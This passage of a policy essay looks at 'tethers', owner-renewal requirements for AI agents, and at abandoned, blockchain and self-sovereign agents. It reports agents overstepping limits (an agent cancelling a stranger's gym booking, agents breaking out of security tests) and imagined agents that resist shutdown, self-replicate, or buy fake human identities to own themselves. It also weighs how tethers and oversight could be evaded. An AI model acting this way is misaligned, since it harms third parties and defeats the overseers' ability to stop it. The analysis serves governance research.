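The operator could have automated the daily confirmation. They had already told the agent to schedule almost everything and manage the schedule itself, and this is the sort of chore people automate. A few lines of code could send the confirmation, or the agent could send it as a scheduled task.

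A confirmation of this kind is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers a stop. If a script sends it, the signal proves only that an account exists and that some machine is still on. The owner could lose interest for a year while the registry received a confirmation every day, and its records would look the same as if the owner were still looking after the agent. Without a tether, other people can at least see that nobody has vouched for the agent recently.

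An intruder can also exploit automated renewal. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes how an attacker who obtains an instance's access token can take it over completely and run any code on its host. If the renewal script and its password are on the same machine, the attacker can keep renewing the permission in the owner's name. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, stores secrets locally without encrypting them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register. The new version's easier installation postpones the complicated settings, and its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. If a tether were another optional setting, it would probably stay off too.

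A registry could block scripts by requiring a fingerprint or a touch on a physical security key, on a device separate from the agent's machine. *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun 2026) records that a much weaker obstacle stopped the agent on 11 February, when it tried to open an account on GitLab, a rival of GitHub. It had no preferred username and was apparently waiting for the operator to supply one. But a physical check proves only that a person was present, and MJ Rathbun's operator would have passed it every day.

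### What it costs to ask for attention

Renewal could require the owner to look at what the agent has been doing. A quiz on the agent's recent activity would not verify this, because a language model with access to the log could answer at least as well as the owner. The registry could instead show the owner a summary before accepting a fingerprint, but it could not tell whether they had read it.

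Reading logs also takes time. Ten minutes a day comes to about 61 hours a year for each agent, while the appeal of OpenClaw, as Shambaugh describes it, is that people can start an agent and come back in a week to see what it has done. UNIAN's *ШІ зламав сайт спортзалу і скасував чуже бронювання, щоб записати свого власника*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions research in which office workers spent over six hours a week supervising AI and found it tiring and irritating. Hobbyists would be doing this work unpaid. A hobbyist who has to read a log every evening will probably either turn the agent off, which may be a good result, or learn to approve without reading.

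In the matplotlib case, the agent brought comments to its operator, and the operator told it to stop asking. More frequent prompts would probably have received the same response.

Even an owner who pays attention may find out too late what an agent has done. UNIAN also reports that an Australian asked his OpenClaw agent to get him into a popular gym class. When he asked whether he could move up the waiting list, the agent tested a flaw in the booking system by cancelling the booking of the person at the top. The owner was shocked and told it to put the person back, but it could not.

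A tether could prompt the owner less often and at better moments, such as when the agent's instructions change. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md already included an instruction to notify the user if the agent changed the file, but that was only text the agent could edit. A registry could suspend the permission until the owner approved the changed lines. An owner who pays no attention to a daily "still running?" prompt might stop to read a new line telling the agent not to back down. This would still rely on the harness to report changes accurately, and if the agent rewrote its file every day, the owner would soon approve those changes by reflex too.

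A complaint is another good time to ask the operator for an answer. Suppose Shambaugh had complained to the registry on 12 February, the day after he rejected the code, and the operator had had 24 hours to answer in person. If they had ignored the request, the agent would have stopped on 13 February, about four days before they came forward. If they had answered and kept the agent running, they could no longer have claimed that they weren't really watching.

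The obvious risk is false complaints. Two commenters on Shambaugh's third post reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to respond. People willing to do that would also file complaints against agents that had done nothing wrong. The registry would need staff to read complaints before acting on them, so it would take over some of the work of watching hobbyists' agents from their owners.

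## Owners who move on, close down or die

MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent at any time. But when the employee who set up an agent changes jobs, the company running it closes or its private owner dies, there may be nobody left who can stop it. Tethers should work best in these cases, because nobody is trying to get around them.

### What the surveys counted

The best-known figures on neglected agents in organisations come from the survey that *Who Can Say No?* cites. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body for secure cloud computing, collected 418 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, a vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

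The headline figure of 82 per cent is a loose measure. It is the share of respondents who had discovered, in the past year, at least one agent they had not known about. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post on Token Security's website, describes these as any "AI agent or autonomous workflow" that someone had created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. A script on a timer could count as an autonomous workflow, and respondents made their discoveries most often in internal automation and scripting environments. The manager whose staff built the agent may also have approved it. The figure covers only agents that respondents had already found, so it does not measure how many are still undiscovered.

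The answers about incidents are another reason to doubt the survey. About 65 per cent of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, and none reported one without material harm to the business. Minor incidents are common in every other kind of computing, so respondents probably counted only the serious ones.

The answers about retirement deserve more trust, because respondents were describing their own procedures and had little reason to make them look worse. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59 per cent of organisations clearly document what their agents are for and 68 per cent review their permissions, but only 21 per cent have a formal process for retiring them. Just 19 per cent are highly confident that they retire agents fully. Organisations without a formal process don't necessarily leave old agents in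 place, since a small company may simply delete them.

Another vendor, Arrakis Security, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). About 76 per cent of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run for 180 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, and these would look idle on the 60-day measure about a third of the time even if nobody had abandoned them. The 180-day figure is harder to explain by infrequent use, but one security company's customers may not be typical.

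About a quarter of the dormant agents would start on receiving an unsigned webhook from outside the organisation, and in some cases anyone who knew the web address could send one. The agent would then run with the access it had when people stopped using it. A tether therefore has to stop abandoned agents that are still running and keep idle ones from restarting.

Many organisations also depend on a person to stop their agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, in which only 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Most had to intervene by hand or take the whole application offline. Both work only if somebody knows the agent is there.

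### A named owner, a purpose and an end date

Several proposals would have organisations keep a record of every agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would list each agent's owner, business purpose, start date and next review date, and the systems it can reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the person or process that authorised the agent and how long its permission is valid. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that creating an agent should trigger the choice of an owner, a written purpose and a review of permissions, whichever team creates it.

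The written purpose matters most when the owner leaves. A successor who finds an agent called "sync-test-2" with no explanation cannot tell whether anything depends on it, and will probably leave it running to be safe. The end date covers cases where there is no successor or the successor never looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a machine account that somebody made for a project and forgot, which can still read the customer database. Its remedies include credentials that expire within minutes and reviews of machines' access on the same schedule as people's.

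Microsoft already sells a similar system, Entra Agent ID, for managing agents' accounts. Each agent has a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose, and an owner, who handles the technical side. Microsoft advises customers to assign both when they create the agent. If the sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft says, the system passes the sponsorship to their manager. An agent's access to resources can also have an end date. As it approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can let the access lapse or request an extension, which needs fresh approval.

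The automatic transfer keeps the sponsor field from going blank, but it can produce an owner in name only. If an analyst who sponsors a dozen agents resigns, her manager becomes the sponsor of all of them, though he may never have heard of most. He may get an email about the transfer, but if he ignores it, the records still look complete. A group can also act as sponsor, and Microsoft gives every member the same rights over the agent. The agent then still has a sponsor when one person leaves, though each member may assume that another is monitoring it.

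Microsoft is also previewing a policy that warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to the product's documentation. Administrators have to enable the policy. It would catch the idle agents that Arrakis counted, but it would miss an abandoned agent that runs a job every night, because that agent is never inactive. Catching that agent requires tracking how long it has been since its owner last attended to it. Another preview feature, periodic reconfirmation, comes close to the renewal by a person that a tether needs.

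None of this covers an agent that works under an employee's own login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, objects to this arrangement because services cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's. It proposes giving the agent a separate identity linked to the person who delegated the work. However, when an employee leaves and the IT department closes their account, an agent using that account normally loses its access too. An agent with its own identity lacks this accidental tether, so the organisation has to create a deliberate one.

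### Logging an agent out and removing it

A company that no longer wants an agent can end its session or remove its identity. Ending the session cancels the credentials the agent is currently using, much as a website logs a customer out, but the agent's account still exists, so a new session can begin later. South warns that if the company only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted status with other systems, which someone could misuse.

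The company deletes the agent's identity from its central login system, which also invalidates the credentials that depend on it. The login system then signals every connected service to remove the agent from its lists of permitted users. Someone still has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent managed, such as stored data.

People also make the opposite mistake of deleting the agent but forgetting its keys. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) notes that deleting an agent from its platform's dashboard leaves behind the credentials it used elsewhere. If the agent shared a key with two other automations, nobody can tell which permissions belonged to it, and cancelling the key would break the other two. The article recommends testing after shutdown whether any access still works. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the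 AI company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key and cancelling that key with the provider that issued it.

Removing an agent completely can also cause damage. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer's record up to date, and a separate system that reads the record every Monday to prepare renewal quotes. Weeks after somebody deletes the agent, the company sends out a quote based on outdated information. In another example, an agent helps decide loan applications for 18 months before a better model replaces it. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. Those reasons depend on the model, instructions and data in use on the day of the decision, and routine cleanup may have erased all of these.

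Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix, also speaking to IT Brew, therefore suggests studying the agent's last 60 days of activity and then deactivating it without fully removing it, so the company can bring it back. Microsoft's preview policy likewise leaves a year between disabling an agent's identity and deleting it. During that time an owner or administrator can restore the agent, but a sponsor cannot.

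When a tether expires, the effect is similar to disabling the agent. The agent loses its permission, but an owner who was only on holiday can renew it the following week. If the owner never comes back, the account and its stored keys remain, and anyone who takes them over may be able to revive the agent. A complete tether would also need a later date on which the registry deletes the agent's identity and services cancel its keys, with records of past decisions kept elsewhere.

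### When the whole company fails

All these procedures depend on the organisation still existing. Suppose the travel firm from earlier, whose agent rebooks customers after cancelled flights, stops trading without anyone switching the agent off. The firm had bought credit with a model provider, prepaid a year's server rental, and opened free booking accounts with several airlines. The agent costs $4 a day in model use.

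| What the agent uses | Position when the firm closes | When it lapses unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $600 of prepaid credit | Day 150 |
| Rented server | 200 days already paid for | Day 200 |
| Web domain and email | 300 days already paid for | Day 300 |
| Airline booking accounts | No fee, permanent key on the server | Never |

The agent stops when the first thing it needs runs out, which here is the model credit on day 150. It may run longer than that, because an agent with less to do uses less credit, and fewer customers will write in now that the firm has closed. If its costs fall to $1 a day, the credit would last 600 days, and the agent would instead stop on day 200, when it loses its server.

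If the founder of this small firm had instead paid for the model provider and the server with her own credit card and agreed to automatic renewal, closing the company's bank account would not stop the agent. It would run until she noticed the charges, or until the card expired and the suppliers failed to collect payment. She would still be alive and easy to find, but she might believe her responsibility ended with the firm.

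The server holds the airline key, and the founder or a former developer may have a copy. When the host wipes the server after day 200, the airlines will still accept any copies. Arrakis found that 19 per cent of the agents it examined used keys that never expired. After day 300, a stranger who buys the firm's domain can receive mail sent to its old addresses. That mail may include password-reset messages, which the stranger could use to get into the firm's accounts.

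An insolvency administrator, who takes charge of a failed company's property and debts, could stop all this but might never learn that an agent is running. Administrators look at bank statements, contracts and lists of assets, and they question staff. A payment to a model provider looks like any other software subscription. The server was paid for a year ahead, so no bills arrive in the months after the collapse. If an employee built the agent with a no-code tool, it may not appear in any contract. Most respondents to the Alliance's survey had come across agents they didn't know about while their own security teams were still at work, and an administrator arrives as an outsider after many of the staff have gone.

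A registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues propose could help here, because it would name the firm as the agent's principal. The administrator would need to search it by company to find all the firm's registered agents with a single request. If the owner had to confirm daily that the agent should keep running, it would also stop within a day of the last confirmation, about 149 days sooner than in the example. Such a sudden stop could leave a passenger's rebooking half done. The administrator would need authority to take over the daily confirmation, because they might want to restart the agent for a few weeks to finish refunds, or might hope to sell it with the rest of the business.

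The travel firm and its closure are invented and not based on a documented insolvency. The weakest assumption is probably that the firm paid for so much in advance. If it paid monthly by company card, the agent might stop within weeks without any tether, though the airline key would still work.

### When the owner of a blockchain agent dies

Someone who runs an agent from an ordinary account leaves behind much the same situation. The agent works until the bank closes the card or a relative unplugs the computer. Blockchain agents are different because they can earn the money that pays their bills. Hu and Fangting describe owners who set them to trade or sell analysis and keep the surplus. The travel firm's agent had a fixed sum that would run out on day 150, but an agent that covers its own costs has no such end date.

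The owner's secret key never expires, so nothing on the ledger changes when the owner dies. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, but nobody to serve them on. An owner who loses the key is as powerless as that family.

Some owners give up part of their control when they launch an agent. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into, lets the agent create its own keys and keep them inside. Nobody else, including the person who launched the agent, can then copy the keys or sign for it. Outsiders can do little to intervene either. In 2016, the Ethereum network had to make a disputed change to its shared rules to halt a single program, The DAO.

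### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

In a speculative paper released in August 2026, Hu and Fangting explored what a rule against ownerless agents might look like on such a network. They wrote ERC-42424, an imitation Ethereum technical standard that requires every on-chain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then played both sides of a six-turn contest over it, in dialogue with language models. The defenders wrote the rules and the attackers tried to defeat them, with three turns each.

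The game starts with the current arrangement, in which owning an agent means holding its key. The attackers respond by waiting for the owner to die, after which the agent keeps trading.

The defenders then consider three options. They could terminate the agent, but the network has no way to do that. They could set it free, but then nobody would be responsible for it. They choose the third option, inheritance. When an imagined registry of deaths reports that the owner has died, a period opens in which the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, people who have proved that they are human vote for a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs. The scheme borrows from a real Ethereum standard, ERC-7878, which lets people leave digital tokens in a will. Unlike a token, an agent keeps making deals while its inheritance is being settled.

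Attackers can forge or buy evidence that a living owner is dead, and the protocol will hand them her agents. They can also hide a real death so that whoever holds the keys keeps the proceeds. Worse, a program that automatically transfers valuable property when its owner dies gives someone a reason to kill her.

The defenders respond with more checks. Several independent witnesses must put up money and agree that the owner has died. The owner gets time to object by proving she is alive, and a delay on transfers leaves time to contest a theft. Heirs must pass stricter tests of humanity, such as biometric enrolment. Each check brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that the blockchain's designers meant to avoid. The checks also make a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one.

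In the last case, the agent itself is the attacker, and it breaks no rule. It sets up an empty online collective to serve as its community, buys proofs of personhood on a grey market and hires people through labour platforms to pass the biometric checks. It then names a new wallet that it controls as heir. When the owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, so the agent owns itself, although the records show a verified human owner whom nobody ever meets.

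All of this is a thought experiment. The death registry and the mature system for proving humanity do not exist, and Hu and Fangting chose the moves for both sides. The game can expose weak points in a rule, but it doesn't show how often anyone would exploit them or whether any current agent could carry out the last move. Hu and Fangting concede that compliance would be voluntary, since people can build agents without the standard. They leave open what happens when an heir refuses the agent.

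Several of the attacks depend on the tether being inherited and would be weaker if it expired instead. If the registry requires regular confirmation from the owner, it can stop the agent when the confirmations cease, without proof of death. Someone who silences the owner or interferes with her confirmations would then not gain control of a working agent. A rival might still want the agent stopped, and the owner's heirs may have their own motives. Stopping an agent halfway through a trade may also leave the estate with a loss.

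The fake owner is harder to rule out. In the game, a hired person needs to pass the check only once. If the tether required a fingerprint every day, at $2 each, the agent would have to pay $730 a year. An agent that trades profitably could afford that, though one that barely covers its costs could not. The registry would at least hold a real person's name, but that person might know nothing about the agent and be unable to stop it. The incapacitation gap would then remain, with a paid stand-in as the responsible party.

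### What the owner decided beforehand

A tether works for an agent whose owner has moved to another job, provided that a person has to renew the agent's permission and the services it uses check for that permission. It would also have stopped the failed travel firm's agent and cut off the firm's airline key. A dead hobbyist's agent would stop too, unless the hobbyist had left a script to renew the permission. All three agents depend on companies that can refuse them service, and none of the owners set out to prevent that.

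The owner of a blockchain agent may have given up control of it years before dying. If the agent earns its own money, holds keys that nobody can extract and buys computing from sellers who don't ask for the registry's token, withdrawing the token after a missed confirmation has no practical effect. The family cannot add a tether afterwards, because that would require the control the owner gave up at launch. The problem is the same whether the owner sealed the keys to protect the agent from thieves or to let it run forever.

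An owner could use the permanence of on-chain programs, which prevents a tether from being added later, to protect one set up before launch. The owner would put the agent's money in a program that pays its bills only if a person has signed a confirmation within the past 30 days. Neither the agent nor a thief could then remove the check, as someone could if it ran on a home computer. The program would also have to limit whom the agent can pay, or the agent could move its savings to an unrestricted wallet before the deadline. Even with that limit, new customers might still pay into an unrestricted wallet.

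This arrangement is a serious risk for the owner, because losing the signing key would lock up the money as well as stop the agent. A second person with their own key, perhaps the heir that Hu and Fangting's protocol requires, would reduce the risk, but that person could also stop the agent or be tricked into keeping it running. An owner who chose a blockchain so that nobody else could interfere would have little reason to hand out a second key.

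## Agents built to run without an owner

An owner may seal an agent's keys on a blockchain only to keep thieves out, but some developers advertise agents that need no owner at all. In February 2026 the developers of a platform called Conway claimed to have created an AI that could get the resources for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human intervention, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian summary of a think-tank report. An earlier project, Spore.fun, launched in 2024 with agents that hold their own money and breed successors. An agent that really did all this would keep running without an owner's renewal, so a tether could stop it only if someone else required one.

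### What a self-sovereign agent has to do

A developer's announcement is a poor guide to whether an agent can run without people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition for testing such claims. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without needing human involvement.

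An agent built to run without an owner has to work without real-time human oversight and get enough money or computing power to run without a fixed sponsor. It must be able to move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It must also adapt its behaviour or tools when conditions change. The developer still chooses the overall goal, such as earning steady revenue, and the agent changes only how it pursues it. Qu and colleagues keep the goal fixed to make the risks easier to analyse, and they don't recommend building such agents.

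They describe four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least what it costs to run | Shutting down the host or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
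| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its strategies and code when conditions change | Possibly nothing that has worked before |

The levels measure an agent's independence, not whether it has an owner. The failed travel firm's agent is ownerless but sits at Level 1 because it runs on what the firm prepaid. A Level 2 agent may have an owner who checks its accounts every evening.

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period covers its costs over the same period:

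E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts. Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite separately suggest the amounts involved. One builder reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The model company MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. If the blogging agent ran around the clock at that price, it would spend $168 a week and have $32 left. A 16 per cent fall in revenue would eliminate that surplus. Both sources have something to promote, and the figures describe different systems, so the real margin could easily be negative.

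At Level 3, the family of copies survives if new copies start faster than existing ones are removed, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). The surplus from Level 2 limits how fast new copies can start. With a surplus of $32 a week, the blogging agent needs a little over five weeks to save the $168 that a copy costs in its first week. If every copy earned as much and none failed, the number of copies would double about every five weeks. If hosts closed each copy's account after four weeks on average, the family would shrink and eventually disappear.

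### What Spore.fun and Conway did

Qu and colleagues attribute the page explaining Spore.fun to Phala, and Hu and Rong list Phala Network among the platforms that offer computing inside sealed chips. A network that sells computing has a commercial reason to publicise agents that buy it.

Each Spore.fun agent issues its own digital token, uses the proceeds to pay for sealed computing, and reproduces when the token's total market value passes a threshold. Its offspring differ at random in how often they post on social media, how their prompts are worded and how they handle trading funds. Hu and Rong take these details from their earlier study of the project.

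Hu and Fangting also summarise research that observed the agents as a biologist might observe animals. Under market pressure, some survived and others died out. Agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants came to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media alone made their ideologies diverge, which is the main evidence behind the prediction that ownerless agents will drift. The summary supports the claim that software agents reproduced and that some failed, but it gives no number of survivors or typical lifespan. Hu is an author of both papers, so the published evidence on Spore.fun comes largely from one researcher's circle.

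These agents still relied heavily on people. Somebody wrote the reproduction rules and chose the threshold, other people ran the social networks where the agents posted, and, most importantly, somebody had to buy the tokens. According to Qu and colleagues, most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, which are tokens that people buy as a joke or in the hope that the price will rise. An agent that sells meme coins isn't being paid for work. It depends on many sponsors instead of one, and they may lose interest or the platform may change its rules.

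An agent that sells $10,000 of tokens in its first week and nothing afterwards can run for over a year, at $168 a week, without doing anything useful for anyone. It passes the Level 2 test over the first week but fails it over two years, which makes it more like the bot with an endowment that Zittrain worried about than like a business. The builder could also buy the tokens under another name, because a public ledger shows which wallets paid but not who owns them.

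Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a digital wallet. Qu and colleagues count it as a partly self-sovereign agent that its developers built to earn revenue.

The evidence for Conway is much thinner. According to Digi24, the platform's developers claim that the agent funds itself, copies itself and evolves. These claims match the three mechanisms that Qu and colleagues consider necessary. Neither Digi24 nor Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian account of the same think-tank report, names the developers or says who funded the agents, how many kept running or how much help they needed. Both relay the think tank's caution that agents had limited abilities at the time of the launch, though these have improved considerably since.

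In April, two months after Conway's launch, Qu and colleagues still found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and explained why fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist. Conway's launch is good evidence that developers want to offer such agents, but weak evidence that the agents can keep running without human support. To show that they can, Conway's developers would need to publish how much strangers had paid for the agents' work, what the agents cost to run, how many were still running after six months, and how often people had repaired them.

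### What "sovereign" means to different writers

Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026), published on 4 November, covers a report by Ben Hayum, an AI policy researcher, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Hayum uses "sovereign" only for agents that seek their own survival independently of human oversight and that could get computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist being shut down.

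Hayum calls the agents that broke out of cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 "persistent" because they exceeded their limits while working on a task. The label is confusing because *Self-Sovereign Agent* uses "persistence" to mean the ability to survive shutdown by moving or copying, which Hayum's agents lacked.

Hu and Fangting use "sovereign" for an agent whose autonomy comes from the infrastructure it runs on. An agent is sovereign if nobody can switch off its blockchain or open its sealed chip, even if a living owner sets its goal and collects the profit. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent becomes "principal-less". They reserve "self-sovereign" for an agent that has become its own principal and can hold property and name an heir.

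The same agent can therefore be sovereign to one writer and ordinary to another.

| Agent | Hu and Fangting: "sovereign" | Qu and colleagues: "self-sovereign" | CNAS: "sovereign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades on a blockchain with sealed keys while its owner collects the profit | Yes | Only if it can also fund, move and adapt itself | Only if it seeks its own survival outside human oversight |
| Pays several ordinary cloud companies to run its copies, and adapts when one closes an account | No, since each company can switch off its machines | Yes | Yes, if it seeks survival and resists shutdown |
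| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in | No | No | No, "persistent" |

None of these terms means quite the same thing as "ownerless." The trading agent in the first row has an owner who might be easy to find. If she also kept the power to stop it, the agent could be tethered to her.

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball borrows the term "self-sovereign" from Qu's group and distinguishes it from "rogue". He thinks some self-sovereign agents may be lawful and useful, selling services to people and paying their own bills. The distinction matters because an agent that has not yet done anything wrong can still be impossible to stop, and a tethering rule would cover it.

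### How an agent might become sovereign

Digi24 reports that Hayum expects sovereign agents to arise in one of three ways. Someone may tell an agent to survive, an agent may get a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or an agent may conclude that keeping itself running is the best way to complete its mission.

An operator who instructs an agent to survive wants it to run without an owner, but other instructions can lead to the same result by accident. For example, a shopkeeper might tell an agent to keep the shop's prices the lowest in town, a job with no end. She would not mind confirming every morning that she still wants it done. If the agent's host or the services it used checked for her confirmation, the tether would stop the agent when she closed the shop, unless it had already moved somewhere that did not check. A tether therefore gives some protection against accidental sovereignty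 if it is in place before the agent can get around it.

An agent that decides for itself that it must survive is a harder case, because its operator's cooperation may not be enough. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that an agent needs no consciousness or sense of self to protect its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would get in the way of almost any long-term objective. He also expects companies to build most of the abilities this requires, since customers will pay for agents that can work for a long time, spend money and adapt.

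### Why people would release one

Most builders probably want to make money. The owners Hu and Fangting describe collect the surplus from a trading agent and do not want to lose it.

Qu and colleagues outline three ways to divide the earnings once an agent copies itself. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything, which leaves the developer with no income or control. In the second, all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the money. In the third, each copy has a private wallet and, once it holds more than a set amount, passes part of the surplus, like a tax, to a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect that, at least early on, developers will prefer the two arrangements that pay them.

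Others would release an agent as an experiment. Qu and colleagues compare these people to the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free-software project, which all began without a plan for profit. I think the comparison is limited. Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman put their names to the web and GNU and kept working on them for decades. Bitcoin is closer, because its inventor used a false name and then disappeared. But people had to choose to run Bitcoin's software, whereas a released agent can approach people who never chose to deal with it.

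The evidence that people would release ownerless agents for art or ideology is mostly Ball's statement in Hyperdimensional that he has met people who intend to do so, either as performance art or because they believe computation is always safe. This is one person's account of private conversations, and he is the one who calls the believers fanatical. He also uses the anecdote in an essay arguing that such agents are inevitable and that society needs a way to identify them. None of this makes the account implausible, and only one such person would have to follow through for an ownerless agent to be released.

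Qu and colleagues note that a criminal developer could give an agent fraud or phishing as its goal. They also think an agent with an innocent goal could turn to crime by itself if it keeps trying whatever earns more and finds that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Training an agent to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime, because so many will compete for online odd jobs that the pay will barely cover their costs. He imagines agents searching public records and stolen data for secrets that people would pay to keep hidden.

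These motives affect whether the builder can be identified and whether he can still stop the agent. A fraudster wants the proceeds, so he will probably keep access to the wallet and hide his name. The police then have nobody to question, even though he can still stop the agent. An artist may sign the work but give up every means of stopping it, so the person to blame is known but can no longer intervene.

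### Why the reference tether does not work here

An artist could download an open-weight model, write the harness herself, run the agent on her own computer and give it a wallet, intending it to keep running after she loses interest. The tether described earlier begins with registration. If she never registers, the registry issues no token and requires no daily confirmation from her, so when she loses interest, there is no missed confirmation to detect.

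Checks in the harness or by the host don't help much either, because she wrote the harness without one and, as the host, won't refuse her own agent. The agent was built without a tether, so nobody had to defeat one.

The travel firm depended on other companies that could have required a token. The artist, by contrast, controls the model, the software, the computing and the keys, so a tether could be required only by parties her agent deals with later, such as a company that rents it computing, a payment service or a website.

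The timing also matters. Suppose the authorities find the artist a month after the release, and by then she regrets it. She can switch the agent off if it still runs on her computer, but not if it has paid for copies elsewhere and holds keys that she cannot extract. Hu and Rong add that cutting off funding, the traditional way to stop a project, loses its force once an agent earns its own money.

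A builder who wants profit may create something like a tether by accident. With the shared wallet that Qu and colleagues describe, the developer can cut off the copies' funds by withdrawing the money. This works as revocation, so it depends on a person acting. If the developer dies, the copies go on spending from the pool. To cover that case, the wallet would need the payment rule described earlier, which releases money only after a recent confirmation.

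The arrangement that resembles a tax is worse, because the developer receives a share of the agents' earnings but cannot reach the private wallets that keep the copies running. Investigators who follow the payments might find a developer who profits from the agents but cannot stop them.

### Whether costs and profit keep agents attached

Agents built to run without an owner may remain rare, because operating without people is expensive and unreliable, and because most builders want something in return. The record so far gives this view considerable support.

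Ball stresses running costs in Hyperdimensional, and they are the clearest obstacle, since an agent that can't pay them must stop or find a sponsor. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test built from real freelance projects, suggests that it is hard for an agent to earn a living. Qu and colleagues cite its finding that even leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the projects satisfactorily. Newer models would probably do better, but more capable models may also cost more to run, and few tests measure revenue and costs together.

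Qu and colleagues answer that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything. It could find one narrow job that pays, or work only when the work is profitable, and falling computing prices will make more jobs worthwhile. This seems right, but it doesn't show that any agent has kept a profitable niche for long after its builder left. Profitable niches also attract competitors, including copies of the same agent. Sixteen copies of the blogging agent would publish 32,000 posts a week, each of which would probably earn far less than ten cents.

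The risk of failure is another reason for agents to stay attached to an owner. Qu and colleagues explain that an agent relies on its own earlier output, so a small mistake can spread through everything that follows, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can lose abilities it used to have. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each day of an error it cannot recover from on its own. It has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. If a person is there to restart it, the same error stops it for only a few hours. Running copies reduces the risk somewhat, but they share the same code and often the same source of income, so one change to a platform's rules could stop them all.

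A developer who wants income has a reason to stay in touch with the agent, but might also give up some control over it to protect that income. Qu and colleagues point out that developers lose money when a platform suspends an account or changes its rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform may be worth more to them. Such an agent would still be attached to someone who profits from it, though it might be impossible for anyone to stop.

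The argument doesn't apply to artists, ideologues and people who want to see what happens, since they don't need the agent to pay them. They may also be willing to cover its initial costs. An agent with a year's computing paid in advance doesn't need to earn anything that year, so the difficulty of earning enough to keep running would only limit how long it lasts and how far it spreads.

The sceptic is probably right about most of the agents built so far. Spore.fun's agents depended on token buyers and on rules that people had written, and Conway's builders published no results to support their claims. The sceptic's view is a less reliable guide to the next few years. In Hyperdimensional, Ball suspects that the best current systems may already have the necessary abilities, although he is very unsure how many agents could earn enough this way to keep running. Qu and colleagues add that rare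 things can matter, as early computer viruses did.

A few releases might matter out of proportion to their number, mainly because released agents can copy themselves. Take the earlier mix of 90 abandoned agents and 10 released ones, in which tethers stop about 65 per cent. If the released agents double every five weeks or so, as the blogging agent could with its $32 surplus, there would be 160 of them after 21 weeks. Tethers would still stop about 65 abandoned agents, but that would be only 26 per cent of the total. This growth depends entirely on the surplus. If each agent earned $168 a week instead of $200, it could never pay for a copy, and there would still be at most ten released agents.

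## Enforcement by model providers and computing hosts

An artist who releases an agent without a tether still needs a model and a computer to run it on. If she buys either from a company, that company can require a tether. How well this works depends on the four tests set out earlier: whether agents need the service, whether the provider can recognise them, whether they can find a substitute that makes no such check, and whether the provider has a reason to turn them away.

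### What a model provider can see

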